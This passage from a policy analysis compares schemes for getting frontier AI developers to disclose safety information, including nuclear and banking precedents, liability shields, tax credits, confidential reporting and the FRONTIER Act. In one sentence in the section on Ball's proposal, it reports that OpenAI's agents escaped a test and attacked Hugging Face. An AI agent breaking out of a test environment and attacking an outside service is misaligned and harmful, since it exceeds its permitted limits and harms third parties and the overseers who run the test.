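If sanctions apply only to members, a developer can avoid them by staying out, and harsher sanctions give it more reason to do so. Honest developers may also stay out because they fear that the registry will punish them by mistake. A government that sets strict rules for members therefore risks getting hardly any developers to join.

Penalizing developers that stay out removes this escape. In the incentive model, the penalty has to come with good checks and sanctions, or the absent developers will join but shirk. Leaving has to be penalized too, or members could resign as soon as they had something alarming to report. One solution, suggested by the EmpiriStat order, is to require a developer that leaves to keep reporting on every model it registered as a member.

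### Reactors and banks

Two American programs show how much these details matter. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care. According to the oil spill commission, around 2010 INPO teams of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years and graded it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

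Each year INPO's president showed all the grades to the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer also charged well-graded plants less. No operator had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show that it had equally good oversight or risk losing its insurance.

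INPO also had a regulator's support. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they found workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, so even with a regulator's support the process took more than three years.

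The commission credits INPO with helping to make plants safer and cut emergency shutdowns, though federal regulation probably helped too. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had less success with investment banks. In 2004 it offered to supervise whole banking groups, including parts it could not otherwise regulate. Banks that agreed could use mathematical models to calculate how much capital their brokerage arms needed. They also had a strong reason to join, because European Union law would have restricted their business in Europe unless a regulator at home supervised the whole group. The five largest investment banks all joined. US law also offered another voluntary scheme, but four of the largest banks were not eligible and only Lazard joined, as Cox (2008) acknowledged in *Address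 to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference*.

The SEC's program produced information. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said it let officials see risks in the banks' unregulated companies for the first time. But officials did too little with what they learned. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that staff knew Bear Stearns had borrowed heavily, held too many mortgage investments and managed their risks poorly, but they did not make the bank reduce those risks. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks before finishing its inspections.

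Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements, but in March 2008 its cash and other liquid assets fell from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days. By the time Cox closed the program that September, three of the five banks had collapsed and the other two had reorganised, according to ProPublica's *Flawed SEC Program Failed to Rein in Investment Banks*.

| | INPO | SEC program |
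|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance | Restrictions in Europe, unless another regulator took over |
| Staff | About 400 for 66 sites | About 13 monitors and 7 inspectors for five banks |
| Result of a bad finding | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, word to the regulator | Often none |
| Legal power behind it | The NRC could close a plant | No explicit power over the parent companies |

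In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could withdraw at any time. He was in effect blaming Congress, which had given the SEC no power to make them stay. The inspector general's findings suggest that officials could have done more with the information they had, though they may have hesitated to push banks that could withdraw. The inspector general did not claim that the program's faults caused Bear Stearns to collapse.

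An AI registry would be hard to model on INPO. The oil spill commission worried that oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear operators and would not want rivals to see it, and both problems apply to AI. The commission also thought that a trade association that lobbied against regulation could not credibly police its own members.

Another difficulty is that newcomers may put off joining. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. AI developers that enter the market after a registry opens might also prefer to wait.

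### Pressure on developers outside

Insurers could put pressure on AI developers, as they do on nuclear operators, but perhaps not over the worst risks. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nuclear insurer covers operators' own losses, such as damaged equipment, but not harm to the public. AI insurers could similarly make registration a condition of covering ordinary losses from cyberattacks or interrupted service, although the richest developers could manage without insurance.

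Customers could refuse to use unregistered models, as grain traders had reason to refuse genetically modified crops without a letter from the FDA. But a business that rejects the best or cheapest model takes the whole loss itself, for a benefit that everyone shares. Many would buy the model anyway, unless they feared being sued over it. And a developer that gives its model away has no paying customers to lose. Hadfield and colleagues' proposal to ban the use of unregistered models avoids these problems, but it requires a law.

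A government can more easily exclude unregistered developers from its own contracts. The oil spill commission similarly suggested that the government could give access to public offshore oil only to members of a safety institute. The effect on an AI developer depends on how much it sells to the government. If a developer makes $200 million a year from federal contracts and honest reporting might delay a release worth $1 billion, it will probably give up the contracts. Exclusion also needs written criteria and a right of appeal, so that officials can't use it against companies they dislike.

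A legal backstop is the only one of these pressures that reaches every developer in a country's market, regardless of who its customers are. The EU already has one, because the AI Act binds even companies that refuse to sign the code of practice. The backstop can also come from a different government than the one that runs the program. Investment banks joined the SEC's program partly because of a European law, and a developer that wants to sell in Europe might similarly join an American registry if the EU accepted the registry's filings. The fines would have to be large enough to deter violations, and those in the American state laws may be too small.

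### Do voluntary programs delay better laws?

A voluntary program can give legislators a reason to do nothing. The oil spill commission describes how American power companies that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash adopted their own voluntary plan, and the EPA stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. However, political opposition had already blocked the rules, so without the voluntary plan there may have been no plan.

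Even a successful program can weaken the government oversight behind it. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO has spent decades building, to justify plans for fewer inspections. If new reactor companies stay out of INPO, they could end up with fewer government inspections and no peer inspections.

Voluntary AI commitments have both hindered and helped legislation. The White House accord took the place of federal legislation, but companies' published frameworks gave California a model for SB 53.

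The risk of delay is greatest when nobody has decided in advance what would count as failure. Cox asked Congress for legal authority over investment banks only after Bear Stearns had collapsed. Legislators could instead set a date on which mandatory reporting would begin unless every frontier developer had joined the registry and passed an outside check. One developer's refusal would then subject all of them to mandatory reporting, so the others would have a reason to press it to join. A developer that expected the law to hurt its rivals more than itself might still refuse.

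## How do the proposed incentive schemes for AI developers compare?

A deadline for mandatory reporting needs a legislature that is prepared to enforce it. Several proposals try to avoid relying on a legislature by offering developers a benefit in exchange for information or access, with or without a check that they keep their side of the deal. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would instead require developers to disclose information.

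### Ball's shield against lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the most detailed version of a liability bargain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, wants a government commission to license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

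Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where victims of fraud can't sue the phone company. He also distrusts the courts on this subject because juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved even if another one was more to blame.

A developer loses the shield if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The shield doesn't protect against claims under civil rights, consumer protection or other statutes. It also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so it would not have helped OpenAI after its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Ball suggests that legislators could also weaken or remove the protection for very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million.

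Ball would let each private body decide what it needs to see. Audits could cover internal models, because he would regulate companies rather than individual models. But his outline doesn't require the private body to share what it learns with the government or the public. The shield also excludes internal accidents, so it gives developers no direct reason to disclose them.

If a developer cheats, the private body that certified it can withdraw the certificate. If the private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since each would risk losing protection because of the others' misconduct. But there are so few frontier developers that revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate.

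Some critics accept the idea of competing private regulators but want stronger safeguards. One suggestion is that each regulator post a bond, because the risk of losing future fees may not deter it from being lax today. Another is that it publish its test methods and results. Developers would also still choose their own regulator, and a similar arrangement in Gujarat led pollution auditors to report false figures.

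The Illinois liability bill offers developers similar liability protection without an auditor. It would protect them even in disasters for which Ball would consider removing protection, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion. OpenAI backed the bill in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

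### What the shield is worth to two developers

Suppose losing a lawsuit over misuse costs a developer $400 million. A cautious developer has a 1 percent chance of losing one in a given year, and a reckless developer has a 20 percent chance. (These figures are invented.) A complete shield from liability in these lawsuits is worth $4 million a year to the cautious developer and $80 million to the reckless one.

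The reckless developer could reduce its risk to 1 percent by spending $100 million a year on safeguards, but it doesn't because that would save it only $76 million.

If developers can get the shield by publishing a document that costs $1 million to write, both the cautious and the reckless developer will publish one. Excluding reckless and deceitful developers from the shield helps only when injured people can prove the misconduct. If they can prove it half the time, the shield is still worth $40 million to the reckless developer, ten times what it is worth to the cautious one.

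Suppose there is also a certifier that requires the $100 million safeguards, and certification costs each developer $3 million in fees and staff time. Honest membership would cost the reckless developer $103 million and save it $80 million, so it prefers to mislead the certifier. If audits catch half of such deceptions and the only penalty is losing the shield, the developer still gains an average of $17 million a year by deceiving the certifier.

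| Terms | Cautious developer's yearly gain | Reckless developer's yearly gain from joining without new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Shield for a published document | $3 million | $79 million |
| Same, but void if someone proves recklessness or deceit | $3 million | $39 million |
| Same exclusion, with certification and audits | $1 million | $17 million |
| Same, with a $40 million fine for deceiving the certifier | $1 million | −$3 million, so it stays out |

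The cautious developer gains so little from joining that it would stay out if certification cost $5 million. If the fine were also removed, the scheme's only member would be the developer that was deceiving it.

The fine keeps the reckless developer out but doesn't make it safer or more open. If staying out also cost it federal contracts worth $30 million a year, honest membership, which leaves it $23 million worse off, would be better for the developer than refusing. But deception would be better still for it unless the fine was more than $80 million.

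If Ball is right about the courts, the shield attracts better members. Suppose plaintiffs sue rich companies almost at random, so that both developers have a 10 percent chance of losing a case. Complete protection is then worth $40 million to each. With the exclusion for recklessness, the shield is worth $20 million to the reckless developer and still $40 million to the cautious one. This assumes, doubtfully, that courts can recognise recklessness even though they are poor at judging ordinary carelessness.

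Ball also considers a weaker reward, in which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. He expects some companies would then decline to join. But the presumption would do little to protect careless developers, because plaintiffs could defeat it with evidence of carelessness, so fewer would join just so they could be careless.

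### Arbel's tax credits, contracts and medals

The law professor Yonathan Arbel thinks governments should pay for safety because American politics has made it hard to require. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes several rewards:

- a tax credit for developers' spending on safety research
- a tax credit for customers who use certified AI systems, of perhaps 10 percent of the price
- a "charter" giving safety leaders priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data
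- a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish certain safety practices or tools

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which drew rich drug companies into developing treatments for rare diseases. AI developers are also rich, but he argues that a credit would influence where they assign their next team of engineers. He notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and gave it 1 or 2 percent.

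One objection is that developers would relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel agrees that the two are hard to tell apart, since many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability. In a companion paper, he and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose audits and formal attestations. He also argues that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputations.

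Preventing developers from using safety money to build stronger models wouldn't stop them from relabelling planned research as safety work. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $500 million on research that makes its models more reliable. With a 20 percent credit, it could call this safety research and collect $100 million without changing any experiments. A credit that paid only for spending above a developer's past level would waste less money.

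The research credit doesn't reward disclosure, because a developer could collect it and keep every alarming result private. It could still help a registry by subsidizing testing, which would give developers more to report.

The customer credit is better at attracting safe developers because, if the certification tests are sound, a safe developer can pass them cheaply and a risky one can't. The credit would also put pressure on foreign developers that sell to Americans, as Arbel says energy-efficiency credits did with foreign appliance makers. But he acknowledges that nobody yet has a full set of criteria for a safe AI system. Until someone does, a certificate could mislead customers just as a badge that any developer can get would.

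Arbel is most confident about prestige, which he considers hard to fake. One of his examples, the low injury rates in OSHA's program for safe workplaces, is weak evidence because of how OSHA selected members and because it seldom verified their figures. The medal would at least require winners to publish something, but they would mostly publish successes.

### Reports in return for reports

The confidential scheme in Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, is the closest of these proposals to a safety registry. Hadfield was one of the authors, along with researchers at Google DeepMind. The scheme divides information by who needs it:

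| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| How the developer builds, trains and deploys its models | Government only |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, independent experts and participating developers |
| Safeguards and risk management, including where they failed | Government, independent experts and participating developers |

Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, only developers that contribute reports would receive those of other participants. Rivals and outside experts could see sensitive reports without the developer's name, but the government would know who had filed them. Kolt and colleagues admit that rivals might still guess which developer filed a report, for example from the tests it describes.

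This reward grows as more developers join. Suppose each honest file is worth 1 to every other member. The safe developer in the incentive model loses 2 by reporting, so it gains nothing by joining until at least three others are reporting honestly. The risky developer loses 8, so even four honest files would not persuade it to report candidly. It might file something bland and read everyone else's reports. Kolt and colleagues' rule would prevent the free riding that the federal cyberthreat service allowed, but it can't ensure that a contribution is worth reading.

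Kolt and colleagues list misreporting among the obstacles to their scheme. Their remedy in the voluntary version is a kind of bond, which developers pay before joining and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. This improves on an ordinary fine because the registry already holds the money and a developer that leaves early could forfeit whatever hasn't been returned. Someone would still have to judge good faith, but Kolt and colleagues name no auditor for the voluntary version. They reserve approved auditors, legal penalties and protection from liability for a version backed by regulation.

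Developers also have a reason not to share reports of near misses with rivals. These reports are most useful to companies running similar systems, as pilots' reports are to other airlines, but a detailed one could show a competitor how far ahead the developer is. The scheme tries to avoid this by having incident reports describe the hazard but leave out the model's design and training. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate, because a method for aligning a model can also make it more capable.

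### A brokers' regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes rules, inspects firms' records, and can fine or expel firms.

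FINRA's power over its members comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. A broker that refuses to cooperate can lose its business. An AI body with the same legal backing could demand candid reports from both safe and risky developers. If the body lacked that backing, a developer it expelled could keep selling its models, and the body would have little more power than the chemical industry had under Responsible Care.

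FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so losing one would have little effect on it. A body for frontier AI might depend on five companies for its budget and most of its expertise. Developers could not shop around for a lenient regulator, as they could under Ball's proposal for competing regulators, but there would be no rival regulator trying to show that the body had become lax.

### Compulsion: the FRONTIER Act

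Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its duties increase with a company's size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report at release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
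- Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and report on the risks of models they use internally.
- Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO).

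The yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The IVO checks whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the three state laws don't address. It has access to staff and unredacted records, and it reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

The bill would also fill some gaps in state incident-reporting laws, because it counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. A violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. The separate penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company spending billions, although courts could also order the company to comply.

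IVOs resemble the private bodies in Ball's plan, but without the liability shield. Ball was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom when he wrote the plan. Fathom, which says it developed the independent verification model, has applauded the bill. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He likes that it licenses expert verifiers and doesn't fix technical standards in law, where they could quickly go out of date.

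An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer did not carry out. This is close to the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues recommend, because the checker is penalised for problems it misses. But developers would still choose their own IVOs.

The standard the IVO applies is also vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly warns that the audits in OpenAI's plan for a federal law depend on methods that don't exist yet. The IVO bill allows some time to develop methods, because the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the government licenses one with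 room for clients.

In exchange for federal rules, states could no longer impose their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. All developers would benefit from a single set of rules, whether or not they were candid.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees as of early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Trump prefers the voluntary accord he announced later that month, which makes passage harder. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

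### Why OpenAI supports the audits

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily submit models for federal review in exchange for liability protection and relief from state rules on model security, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. By September 2026, it had shifted to backing the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, though not necessarily the whole bill. This was its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

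Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gives the company's reasons in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He writes that AI's growing role in developing its successors "demands more than voluntary commitments". He argues that shared standards would replace rules each laboratory writes for itself, and that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. OpenAI prefers federal assessments because they would set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

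OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want a mandate. A developer that discloses alone gives its rivals an advantage, but it loses much less if everyone else discloses too. OpenAI has since promised the White House to hire an auditor anyway, so a legal duty might add little to its costs. Federal law would also free it from the state rules it had long wanted to avoid, although it has supported several of them.

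The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is more suspicious, noting that large laboratories already do most of what OpenAI wants the law to require, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds weaken this objection, because its audits would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A rival that grew past that threshold would still have to pay for compliance while trying to catch up.

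### Every proposal on the same test

The table treats Hassabis's body as a copy of FINRA, including compulsory membership.

| Proposal | What the developer discloses, and to whom | What it receives | Worth more to | Does the benefit depend on verified disclosure? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certification | Whatever a private body asks for | Shield from misuse lawsuits | Risky developers, unless lawsuits are random | Yes, through yearly audits | No shield |
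| Illinois liability bill | Safety documents, to the public | Shield from lawsuits over disasters | Risky developers | No | No shield |
| Arbel's research credit | Research spending, to auditors | Lower taxes | Developers with the most research they can call safety work | Only of spending | Higher taxes |
| Arbel's customer credit and charter | Evidence of safety, to a certifier | More sales | Safe developers, if the tests work | Yes | Lost sales |
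| Arbel's medal | Some safety practices, to the public | Prestige | Safe developers | Partly | Almost nothing |
| Confidential reporting | Tests, incidents and near misses, to government, experts and members | Other members' reports | Developers with the most to learn | Not in the voluntary version | No access to others' reports |
| FINRA-style body | Records, to the industry's inspectors | Permission to do business | Both | Yes, through inspections | Loss of business |
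| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, tests and incidents, to government, auditors and partly the public | One set of national rules | Both | No, every developer gets it | Fines and court orders |

Of the voluntary proposals, the liability shields appeal most to risky developers, so verification is most important for those schemes. Arbel's customer credit appeals to safer developers, but a company with an alarming test result might give up the credit. A developer that refused a voluntary scheme would generally lose only the benefit on offer, unless customers or the government treated the refusal as a warning.

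The confidential reporting scheme is designed to collect the most useful information but has the weakest means of getting it. Developers would report near misses to people who could learn from them, but could leave out the worst ones without much fear of discovery. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would punish a developer for hiding the theft of a model, but its sponsors' summary describes no leniency for a developer that promptly reports its own mistake. Congress could add leniency of the kind that pilots get, since the Act would introduce a reporting penalty that could be waived.
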